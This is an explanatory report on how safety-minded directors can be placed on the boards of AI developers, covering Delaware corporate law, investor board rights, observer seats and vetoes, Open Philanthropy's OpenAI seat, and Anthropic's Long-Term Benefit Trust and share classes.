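# Securing safety-minded directors on the boards of AI developers

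## How boards are elected and what makes a director safety-minded

Every company that develops advanced AI has a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and holds final authority over what the company does. In most companies, the shareholders elect the directors. If managers want to release a model that their own researchers consider dangerous, or to hurry a project because a competitor is ahead, the board can stop them, and can replace them if they persist. A safety director is a director chosen because he or she knows the risks of advanced AI and gives weight to them. The nominating holder is whoever chooses that director, such as an investor, a trust, a foundation or a group of shareholders.

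Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said when it announced its governance structure in 2023 that it had incorporated there, like most large US companies. Delaware's corporate statute therefore governs its board, wherever the company has its offices.

### What a board decides

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a company's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". In practice, boards mostly direct the business rather than manage it themselves. *The Delaware Way*, a state guide for general readers, lists long-term plans, strategy, and the hiring and firing of senior executives among the board's own decisions. Mergers and sales of substantially all the company's assets generally need the consent of both the board and the shareholders. The executives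 hire everyone else and run the company from day to day, which at an AI developer includes training and testing models.

Shareholders own the company, but only the board has the authority to manage it, according to the online textbook Open Casebook. Shareholders therefore cannot order the company to hold back a model, though they can change who sits on the board.

The board may also delegate work to committees. In any Delaware company formed since mid-1996, a committee of one or more directors can exercise nearly all of the board's powers, apart from changing the bylaws and approving matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. A board could therefore give a safety committee the final say over releases. *Recent Developments for Directors* (Thompson, Halverstam and Cooper, 2026) reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have recently taken a milder step, assigning AI oversight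 to a particular committee, such as audit or governance.

By default, a board can vote when more than half of its directors are present, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can meet and three of them can pass a decision. A single safety-minded director will lose any vote on which the others agree, unless the charter gives that director extra votes, which Delaware allows. Even without the others' support, though, a director can inspect the company's books and records for a purpose related to the job. If the company refuses, it must prove to a court that the purpose was improper.

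That power matters because most of what directors know comes from the people they are supposed to oversee. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers' reports, though it expects them to read those reports critically.

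Schuett and his co-authors were writing about ethics boards, the advisory panels that some technology companies set up. One of their cases shows that such a panel can do much less than a board of directors. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board of eleven people. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the ethics board, and nine members resigned. Resigning could embarrass the company, but a majority of Axon's directors could have cancelled the drones.

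### How directors win and lose their seats

Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting or, unless the charter forbids it, by written consent. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. The default rule is plurality voting, in which the candidates with the most votes win even if most shareholders oppose them, so when nine people run for nine seats, each needs only one vote.

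Many shareholders dislike that result, and a company can instead adopt majority voting, under which a candidate needs more votes for than against. But a sitting director who loses stays in office until a successor takes over, so majority voting has little effect unless directors submit resignations in advance that take effect if they fall short. Delaware law lets directors make these resignations irrevocable, and it bars the board from repealing a majority voting bylaw that shareholders adopted.

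Neither system gives a minority any seats. In a company with 1,000 shares and nine directors, whoever holds 501 shares can fill all nine seats. Cumulative voting, which a charter may permit, lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate. A holder of 101 shares then has 909 votes (101 times nine) to give to one person. The other 899 shares carry 8,091 votes, which is only 899 each when spread over nine candidates, so the small holder wins a seat. A founder with a majority has little reason to offer cumulative voting.

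Removal is as blunt as election. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can dismiss any director at any time, with or without a reason. There are two exceptions that matter for safety directors:

- A company may stagger its board, dividing the directors into as many as three groups whose terms end in different years. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.
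- The charter may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause.

Anthropic used the second exception when it created a class of shares for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. (At OpenAI a non-profit foundation elects the board.)

However, opponents of a safety director may be able to weaken that director's influence by adding seats, without removing anyone. Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, the sitting directors fill vacancies and newly created seats. If the bylaws let the directors set the size of a five-member board, three of them could add six seats and fill them, subject to any challenge in court. A charter that fixes the board's size prevents this, because the directors cannot amend the charter alone.

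### Which document prevails

A right to put someone on a board must be written down, and its strength depends on where. State law ranks highest, followed by the charter, which is the founding document the company files with the state, and then the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, a charter may not contradict state law, and the bylaws may not contradict either. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 102* describes the charter as the company's basic governing document and a limit on the board's discretion.

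The charter is hard to change. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* normally requires the board to propose an amendment and declare it advisable, and then the holders of a majority of all outstanding voting shares to approve it, so unvoted shares count as votes against. If the change would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class votes separately and can block it. A charter can also require a larger majority for some decisions, and only that larger majority can repeal the requirement.

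Bylaws are easier to change than the charter. Shareholders can always amend them, and the charter may give the board the same power. A safety seat that exists only in the bylaws may therefore last only as long as whoever controls a majority supports it.

Contracts come last in the order, though investors use them often. Shareholders may agree in writing to vote their shares for each other's candidates. A company may also sign an agreement with a shareholder, and for a time it was unclear how much of the board's authority a company could give away in this way. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, struck down parts of one such agreement between the financial firm Moelis & Co. and its controlling founder. The legislature responded with a provision, in force since August 1, 2024, that lets companies make such contracts with current or prospective shareholders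 despite the rule that the board manages the business (Jones Day, 2026). The contracts may include only terms that the company could lawfully have put in its charter (Governance Intelligence).

The founder's agreement survived too. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the challenge came too late, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. The judges left open whether the terms had been lawful under the old law. Anyone drafting a contract for a safety seat today therefore relies on the 2024 statute, though a clause in the charter would be even better.

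### Private companies, listed companies and two special forms

In a private company, the shares belong to founders, employees and investors who bought them in negotiated rounds. Board seats are mostly decided in those negotiations, and the formal election usually just confirms the result. Outsiders cannot freely buy shares. In a listed company, anyone can buy shares on an exchange and vote them, but they may have to persuade many thousands of other holders, and federal securities rules and the exchange's rules apply in addition to Delaware law. OpenAI and Anthropic grew as private companies, while Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years.

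A company with a dual-class structure has two or more classes of shares with different numbers of votes per share. The founders usually hold the shares with more votes, so they can sell most of the company and still choose its directors.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares may sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

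### Expertise, motivation and independence

People who call for "AI experts on the board" often conflate expertise, the ability to judge a risk report, with motivation, the will to act on it, and independence, the freedom to do so without losing too much personally.

A safety-minded director needs to understand the evidence, see safety as the board's responsibility, and be independent enough to vote against a release. Suppose a board must approve the release of a new model, and its papers include a forty-page report on whether the model could help an amateur make a pathogen. One director, a professor of machine learning, sees on page twelve that the testers gave up after a few hours, so the reassuring result means very little. She votes for release anyway, because she thinks misuse is a matter for governments and the board's business is revenue. Even if she changed her mind about that, she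 would still vote for release, reluctantly, because the company pays for her laboratory's computers and the founder, who holds most of the votes, can dismiss her at any time. Another director, a retired judge with a pension and no shares, would have voted no if he had understood that the testing was inadequate.

Companies look mainly for expertise, since it shows up on a CV. Thompson and colleagues describe boards that recruit directors with AI skills and list those skills in their public disclosures, but they do not discuss whether such directors would or could act on a warning. The expertise may also be the wrong kind. The risks that companies most often report include cybersecurity weaknesses, intellectual property disputes and reputational damage, and a director could handle all of these well but be unable to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good.

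Motivation is harder to check. Schuett and colleagues argue that a board needs expertise in risk but must also take the risks seriously and be willing to act, which is less likely if its members care mainly about profits or prestige. A CV can't settle this, and the best evidence is probably what a candidate did in the past when caution meant giving something up. The company's legal form helps only a little. Anthropic argued in its announcement that PBC status lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public, and that shareholders are still the ones who can elect, remove and sue them. All directors also owe legal (fiduciary) duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, which limit what even a strongly motivated director can do.

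A director's independence depends on their financial interests and on who can remove them. Companies often pay directors in shares, which ties their wealth to the share price, and a director may also have a consulting contract or research grant to lose. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member of an ethics board should require a special majority and a special reason, and that no member should be removed over a substantive decision. Delaware law, by default, lets the holders of a majority of voting shares remove a director with or without cause.

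The law uses a narrower concept, the "disinterested director", who has no material interest in a particular transaction and no material relationship with anyone who does. Being nominated by an interested party does not by itself count against a director under this test. A director could pass it on every transaction and still need the goodwill of a founder who wants to release a model quickly.

Having one of the three qualities can also make a person less likely to have the others. Schuett and his co-authors note that the relevant expertise is scarce and qualified people tend to have other obligations already. Many of those who can understand the report will have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or hope to be hired by one.

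### Four questions for any mechanism

The ways of putting a safety director on a board differ a good deal in cost and strength, and four questions bring out the differences:

1. Who may use it? A right that a company grants to its early investors does nothing for a pension fund that buys shares later.
2. What stake does it take? Some routes need a majority of the votes. Others need a large investment at the right moment, and a trust may need no money in the company at all.
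3. Which of the three qualities does it secure? A rule that demands technical qualifications can secure expertise and still let in someone who will never vote against the chief executive.
4. Who can undo it? Somebody may be able to remove the director, amend the document behind the seat, or enlarge the board until one vote hardly matters.

The ordinary shareholder election is a poor way to secure safety-minded directors. Any holder of voting shares may take part, but in a contested race only shareholders who cast a majority of the votes can be sure of electing a director. The procedure does not test candidates for expertise or motivation. It also gives the winner little independence, because without a staggered board the holders of a majority of the shares can remove a safety director soon after a difficult vote without giving a reason.

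## Board seats negotiated by investors in private companies

An investor that buys a tenth of a young company can't expect to win a board seat by voting, since the founders and other investors can outvote it. It bargains for the seat while the company still wants its money. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes this as usual in start-ups that take venture capital, where buying shares is risky and a board seat is one way to reduce the risk. The investor also receives preferred shares, which carry privileges that common shares lack.

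Venture funds negotiate board seats to protect their money, but an investor who worries about dangerous models can do the same. That investor wants a designation right, which lets the holder fill a particular seat under a contract or the company's charter. A nomination right is weaker because it only lets the holder propose a candidate, whom the shareholders may reject.

### From the term sheet to the boardroom

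An investor asks for a board seat in the term sheet, a short summary of the deal that both sides agree on before lawyers draft the longer documents. The seat normally goes to the investor leading the funding round. Fan and Nguyen cite a practitioners' guide that puts the lead investor's usual share at 30% to 80% of the money raised. Smaller investors can also ask for a seat, but the company has less reason to agree.

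Lawyers drafting investors' board rights often start from model documents published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of US venture investors. In its sample arrangement, the charter lets holders of preferred shares elect one director and holders of common shares elect two, and everyone votes together on any remaining seats. This protects the preferred holders' director from the founders, but the charter gives the seat to the whole class, so if a foundation holds a fifth of the preferred shares and three venture funds hold the rest, the funds can choose the director.

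A voting agreement solves this problem. Under NVCA's *Amended and Restated Voting Agreement* (2025), the company, its investors, its founders and certain other shareholders sign, and each shareholder promises to vote for "one person designated from time to time by" a named investor, in this case the foundation. Anyone who later buys new preferred shares from the company or existing shares from a signatory must also sign.

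If a signatory breaks the promise, a court can order it to vote as agreed. The signatories also grant a proxy in advance that lets certain officers or a representative of the preferred holders vote the shares of anyone who votes contrary to the agreement or doesn't respond within five business days of a request. In their notes, the drafters are sceptical about the proxy. Some lawyers think nobody would dare use it when the parties disagreed about what the agreement required, which is when the investor would need it most.

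The agreement also requires the signatories to vote a director out if the investor who chose that director asks them to in writing. That investor then picks the successor. The signatories may not otherwise remove the director, though an optional phrase makes an exception for cause. The investor can therefore have a safety director in such a seat removed over a vote it dislikes, but the founder cannot.

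Amending the agreement requires the consent of the company, holders of an agreed proportion of the founders' shares and holders of an agreed proportion of the preferred stock. Changing the clause that creates a particular investor's seat also requires that investor's written consent for as long as the right lasts. The charter, on which the agreement depends, may be less secure. The board and the shareholders might amend it to abolish the preferred holders' director, and a foundation with a fifth of the preferred stock could be outvoted in the class vote. The foundation should therefore ask for a veto over that change as well.

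Small departures from the model wording can lead to litigation. The law firm Morris Nichols, in *Delaware Supreme Court Interprets Private Company Voting Agreement*, describes a financing of about $7.4 million at Westech Capital. The parties replaced "the holders of a majority of the Shares" with "the majority of the holders", and their dispute over whether to count shares or people reached the Delaware Supreme Court. A foundation with a small holding might well prefer to count people, but it should make sure the agreement is unambiguous.

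### How an investor loses the seat

Other shareholders don't want to guarantee a seat forever to an investor who has sold almost all their shares. The right to a seat therefore usually has a fall-away threshold, an ownership level below which it ends. NVCA offers two versions, one setting a minimum number of preferred shares and the other a minimum percentage of the whole company.

When an AI developer raises money by issuing new shares, an investor who sells nothing still ends up with a smaller percentage of the company. Suppose a foundation holds 15% and loses its right to a board seat if its stake falls below 5%. In each later round, the company issues new shares amounting to 20% of the enlarged total, and the foundation neither buys nor sells shares. Each round then multiplies its stake by 0.8, reducing it to 12%, 9.6%, 7.7% and, after four rounds, 6.1%. The fifth round takes it to 4.9%,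 and the right lapses.

The foundation could buy enough new shares to stay above the 5% threshold, but the cost would rise quickly. If the fifth round raises $10 billion for 20% of the company, the company is worth $50 billion, and buying the missing 0.085% would cost about $42 million. In the sixth round, a stake of exactly 5% would shrink to 4%. Restoring it to 5% would cost about $625 million, even if the share price had not risen.

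A threshold that counts shares avoids this, since issuing new shares doesn't reduce the number an investor already holds. However, NVCA's model charter, *Certificate of Incorporation*, includes a sample "pay-to-play" clause that converts some or all of an investor's preferred shares into common shares if the investor puts too little money into certain later rounds. A foundation that couldn't afford those rounds might then have no preferred shares to count. The seat is just as vulnerable if the company gets into trouble. Fan and Nguyen note that new investors who rescue a struggling start-up may insist on converting the earlier investors' shares or on appointing a new board.

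Under the model terms, the foundation also cannot pass its seat to a like-minded organisation along with its shares unless the terms are amended.

Even an investor that keeps every share loses its right to a board seat when the company lists, because the model agreement ends with the first underwritten public offering. Companies can sign a new agreement then, but they tend to do so with people who already control them. Vice Chancellor Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, describes one that an insurance company signed with its founders and other early owners when it listed in 2018. It lets them choose the nominees for a majority of the board as long as they hold at least 10% of the shares, and they still have this right after selling enough shares to lose their voting majority. After a shareholder sued, a settlement confirmed that others could nominate rival candidates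 and allowed the board to withhold support for their nominees when its fiduciary duties required it. A minority investor who wanted a safety seat to outlast the listing would have to negotiate a similar agreement from a much weaker position.

A sale of the company also ends the agreement. The model includes an optional drag-along clause that requires all signatories to support a sale once agreed groups of shareholders have approved it. A safety-minded investor could therefore have to vote to sell the company to a buyer it distrusts, and lose its seat as a result.

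After a sale, the buyer usually owns all the shares and elects the whole board. The best-known attempt to negotiate independent oversight after a sale was at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Its founders had secured a promise of an ethics board as part of the deal. They then spent years seeking a separate legal structure, arguing that a single company should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. They could still bargain with their expertise and the loyalty of their staff, but they could no longer make the sale depend on Google's agreement. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing.

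### Full seats, observers and vetoes

An investor that cannot get a full board seat may settle for an observer, who can attend meetings and receive papers but cannot vote. Preferred shareholders can also obtain a veto over specified decisions, which they can use without having a representative at board meetings.

| | Full seat | Observer seat | Veto over listed matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the board | One | None | None |
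| Board papers | Yes | Usually, with exceptions | Not automatically |
| Can stop a decision alone | No | No | Yes, if the matter is on the list and the investor holds enough preferred shares |
| Fiduciary duties to the company | Yes | Normally none | Normally none |

A board observer can ask awkward questions and, subject to any duty of confidentiality, warn the investor that something is going wrong. But companies commonly reserve the right to exclude observers when, for example, the board takes legal advice, and a board discussing a dangerous test result would probably have its lawyers present.

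Microsoft held the most prominent observer seat at an AI developer. It had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI without getting a board seat, so it had no say when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. OpenAI gave it a non-voting observer seat later that month, after Altman returned. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. It wrote that the new board had made significant progress and that its own limited role was no longer necessary. Ending the arrangement required no election or charter amendment.

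A veto can be more useful than a seat, because a lone director who votes no will usually lose. Investors' vetoes typically cover financial matters such as mergers and new classes of shares, and they cover the release of a model only if someone negotiates for it. Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* reports that the list of actions needing investors' approval tends to grow as a company raises more money. It also suggests ways for founders to shorten the list, such as dropping the shareholders' vote whenever the board has approved the action. That exception would defeat the purpose of a safety veto, which is to block actions the board has approved but shouldn't have.

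An investor's board seat can also come with something like a veto, as one at Anthropic once did. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes who elected the company's seven-seat board as of October 7, 2026. Preferred shareholders elect one director, Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. Common shareholders elect two, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, though one of its seats is vacant. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain matters listed in a confidential agreement needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the "Electing Preferred Director", whom loops takes to be the preferred shareholders' representative. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so that director could have blocked such a matter with two allies, instead of the three needed under a simple majority rule.

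The current charter has dropped this. If the same director objects to certain new share issues, such as an employee option plan, terms protecting existing investors from dilution take effect. loops found no other special power for her in the charter but suspects that a confidential investors' agreement contains some. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares. Under the model terms, the voting agreement would end when the shares are listed, but Anthropic has not published its own version.

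### What the company itself may promise

A voting agreement governs only how the shareholders vote. Investors often want the company to make promises about its board as well, because a right to name a candidate is weaker if the board can campaign against that candidate or add seats.

In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in February 2024 on promises that Moelis had made to its founder. The company had agreed to seek his approval before eighteen kinds of decision and had given him rights over the composition of its board. The court struck down the approval rights. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2024), it upheld his right to designate board candidates and the company's duties to nominate them and try to get them elected. It rejected the clauses that required the board to recommend his candidates, fill vacancies with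 them, put them on committees and limit its own size.

If that had remained the law, an investor could still have bargained for a safety candidate. But it could not have used this kind of contract to make the board endorse the candidate, keep the board small enough for one vote to matter, or guarantee the candidate a place on the committee that reviews new models.

The same court pointed to a safer route. As the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Validity of “New Wave” Stockholder Agreement Terms* (2024) explains, a board with the necessary authority could issue a "golden share", a single preferred share with the right to appoint directors. The terms of such a share form part of the charter, so they do not conflict with the board's authority in the way that an ordinary contract might. (Anthropic had already created its Class T shares for a similar purpose.)

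Section 122(18) of the Delaware *General Corporation Law*, added in 2024, allows companies to make most of these promises by contract. A company may agree not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies". The statute gives directors and shareholders as examples but does not limit the list to them. It seems, then, that an investor could require a company to get an outside testing organisation's approval before releasing each new model, which might do more for safety than one seat on a board of nine.

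The other party must be a current or prospective shareholder, so a safety charity that owns no shares and doesn't plan to buy any cannot use the section. A court also will not enforce against the company any term that contradicts the charter.

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the lawsuit came too late, without deciding whether the founder's clauses were valid. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) adds that the court avoided discussing section 122(18) in substance. That section did not apply to lawsuits already under way.

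The appeal still changed the law for older agreements. A shareholder can attack a void clause decades later because it never had any effect, but a voidable clause stands unless somebody challenges it in time. Laster explains that under the Supreme Court's new test, a clause is voidable rather than void if the company could have achieved the same result lawfully, such as through a provision in its charter. This makes long-standing agreements much harder to overturn, whether or not the directors they seat are safety-minded.

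### Who would spend money on a safety seat

One objection to this mechanism is that investors who can afford a board seat generally want a return on their money. Fan and Nguyen describe how preferred investors who control a board hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and pay, and steer large decisions such as a sale of the company. A venture fund manages other people's money and has to show them a profit. If it appoints a director who delays a lucrative model by six months, the fund bears part of the cost.

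Investors have some financial reason to care about safety, since a disaster could destroy the company. But they can't lose more than they put in. Suppose a company is worth $50 billion and a release carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the company and do $1 trillion of damage to everybody else. The shareholders' expected loss is $500 million, and the public's is $10 billion. If the release would add $2 billion to the company's value, a director who considers only the value of the shares should vote for it.

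A charity can sign the same documents as a venture fund. NVCA's model excludes investors under sanctions and candidates whom securities rules class as "bad actors", but it has no test of motive. There is a loose precedent from March 2017, when the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

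In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky would oversee that approach jointly with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI might matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. Karnofsky was one of the four directors OpenAI listed in 2018, after Elon Musk had left.

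Karnofsky's case shows how hard it is to find a director who is both qualified and independent. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. They probably made it easier for OpenAI to trust him, but they also meant he was overseeing the work of people he lived with.

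The seat's effect is hard to determine. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. An anonymous commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, wrote that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that a single director's influence is hard to prove. This is weak evidence, and the commenter named no decision that Karnofsky changed. He left the board in 2021.

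Open Philanthropy may have given OpenAI its endorsement as well as $30 million in exchange for the seat. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if OpenAI did not much need the cash, it must have been getting something else, namely the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI had significant other sources of money, which fits his argument but doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted the endorsement. A safety investor should consider that its name may help the company recruit staff and reassure critics, whether or not its director ever wins a vote.

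The OpenAI precedent is also of limited use to a charity that wants a seat at a for-profit developer today. OpenAI was then a non-profit without shareholders, so there was no preferred stock, and no later round could dilute the funder below a threshold. The charity would now have to buy shares, probably a lot of them. Federal law taxes private foundations that hold too much of a business or make investments that endanger their charitable purpose, and the Delaware Code by default requires foundations incorporated there to avoid incurring those taxes.

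NVCA's model agreement includes a seat for a "Mutual Director", who must have no affiliation with the company or any investor and whom the other directors choose by mutual agreement. An investor too small to demand its own seat could ask the company to reserve this one for someone who understands AI risk. But the founder and the chief executive are usually among the directors who choose, and either could reject any candidate who seemed likely to vote against a release.

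## A special share class that elects directors at Anthropic

An investor's contractual right to a board seat usually ends when the company lists its shares, and later funding rounds can end it sooner. If the charter gives the seat to a separate class of shares, the holder can keep it through funding rounds and a listing, however small its stake in the company. Anthropic has such a class. The company began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and The Tech Portal reported that day that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a single share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. That share carries no claim on the profits.

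### What Delaware law allows

Section 141(d) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a charter give the holders of any class of shares the right to elect one or more directors. The charter can also set those directors' terms and how many votes each has on the board. The class may contain just one share, which needn't carry dividends or any other voting rights.

Unequal votes can make one board seat very powerful. Suppose a company has seven directors, and a foundation's special share elects one of them. If the charter gives that director seven votes and the others one each, the foundation's director holds seven of the thirteen votes and can win every decision alone. Hardly any founder would agree to this, but some might accept a narrower version, in which the director has seven votes on whether to release a model and one vote on everything else.

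A class seat is also hard for opponents to bypass. If one of the class's directors leaves, the default rule lets the class's remaining directors choose the replacement, rather than the founder's allies on the board. The founder can't abolish the seat simply by amending the charter, because the class votes separately on that change and can block it.

Enlarging the board could still leave the share class with too few directors to matter, but Anthropic seems to have prevented this. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before listing, describes the trust's directors as a majority of the authorised seats, so adding seats for other people should mean adding seats for the trust as well.

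The hard part is creating the share class, which requires a charter amendment. The mechanism therefore works only for people whom those in control already want to empower. Anthropic's founders wanted a body that could check them and their investors, and an outside charity could not have forced them to accept one.

### How the trust came to elect a majority

Anthropic wrote the first version into its 2021 Series A funding documents, under the name Long-Term Benefit Committee. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic had corporate lawyers and law professors look for weaknesses in the design. When it closed its Series C round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T shares, which only the trust may hold. At the same time, it gave investors in the Series C and later rounds a director of their own.

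Ordinary trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which has an aim instead of beneficiaries. It shares Anthropic's aim, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Because there are no beneficiaries to sue, the trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust's terms, along with groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trust is meant to limit the influence of these same parties, so they would probably be quicker to sue trustees for being too strict than for being too lax.

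According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Class T shares would let the trust elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The company phased in the trust's power because the structure was an experiment and it wanted to be able to correct mistakes. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, while a mature one affects more outsiders and needs more checks.

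Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees hold no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Investors therefore have no say in who becomes a trustee, but the company's managers have some influence over who oversees them. Because terms are short, a trustee who falls out with the others could lose their seat within a year.

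Anthropic must also warn the trust before it takes certain actions that could significantly change the company. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares, as loops found in the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. The trust can't veto these actions, but it can use the warning to speak to its directors, or replace them, before the board votes.

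### The five classes of shares

When it listed, Anthropic had five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, including the election of three directors (49.9% of the votes in total) | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | The same matters as Class A (50.1% of the votes) | No |
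| T | The LTBT | The election and removal of four directors, and generally nothing else | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Some of Anthropic's largest investors hold Class N shares, which carry no vote in director elections. The Tech Portal valued Amazon's and Google's stakes at more than $100 billion each at the offering price, but neither company can use its Class N shares to elect a director who would hurry a release. The shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N shares, amounting to roughly 5% of the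 company.

Anthropic submitted several drafts of its S-1 and added the founder share, Class F, after the first, according to a lawyer's comparison in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The seven co-founders own the share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote, so any four of them can normally direct 50.1% of the general votes. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, can't do so alone. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at listing without losing their vote in Founder LLC.

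An investor who bought 10% of the Class A shares would pay up to $110 billion, since all of Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price of $83. The stake would carry 10% of 49.9%, or 4.99%, of the general votes. The investor could not vote for the four Class T directors. In the election of the other three, the founders would outvote the investor by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other Class A holder sided with the investor.

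The investor's votes count for more in one situation, when the founders can't reach a majority among themselves. This could happen if one left and the rest split three against three. The Class F share then generally follows the Class A vote. If everyone votes, the investor's 10% of the Class A shares determines another 5.01% of the total, which doubles the investor's influence to 10%. Holders of most of the Class A shares could then choose all three directors, though the trust's four would still outnumber them. A pension fund worried about AI safety would probably do better to write to the trustees than to buy shares for their votes.

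Class F has no expiry date. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, describing the final prospectus, reports that the class starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic buys the share back for nothing 450 days later, so the founders would keep control for almost eighteen months after dropping below three. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), based on the preliminary prospectus, puts this period at about three years. Libnanews' figures are more specific and come from the later document.

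Once Class F is gone, the Class A holders will decide general matters and elect three directors, while the trust will continue to elect its four. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then also divide into three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms. So someone who bought most of the Class A shares might need several annual meetings to replace the shareholders' directors, and would still not have a majority of the board. The staggered terms would matter less to the trust, provided it could still remove its own directors between elections.

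### Who can overrule the trust

An ordinary shareholder vote cannot remove the trust's directors. Whether shareholders can take away the trust's power to choose them is harder to establish.

Anthropic designed the trust so that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change it and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions "failsafe" and expected most changes to come by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic's 2023 announcement gave no percentages.

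However, loops found no such override in the September 2026 charter, which required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes to turn the Class T share into an ordinary one. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by October 7, 2026. This is plausible, because the agreement governs what the trustees do with their share and could require them to give it up after a large enough vote. The charter also mentions a voting agreement that the trust seems to have signed. Anthropic had not published that agreement either, and loops suspects that it might restrict whom the trust can elect.

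Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the S-1 that Anthropic published in late October and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He and loops don't necessarily disagree, because loops read the September charter, which predates Class E and Class F, two share classes Anthropic created for the listing. Class E votes only on certain limited matters, presumably including whether to overrule the trust. Most likely, then, the founders and employees together can now override the trustees, but the founders alone cannot, and outside investors certainly cannot.

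The size of the majority the founders need matters a great deal. If it were 85% of the general votes, for example, the Class F share would supply 50.1 percentage points, and the founders would need another 34.9 of Class A's 49.9, or about 70% of that class. Outside investors with slightly more than 30% of the Class A votes could then protect the trust. If the founders need only the employees' Class E votes, outside investors have no say, and the trust depends on what Anthropic's staff would do in a crisis.

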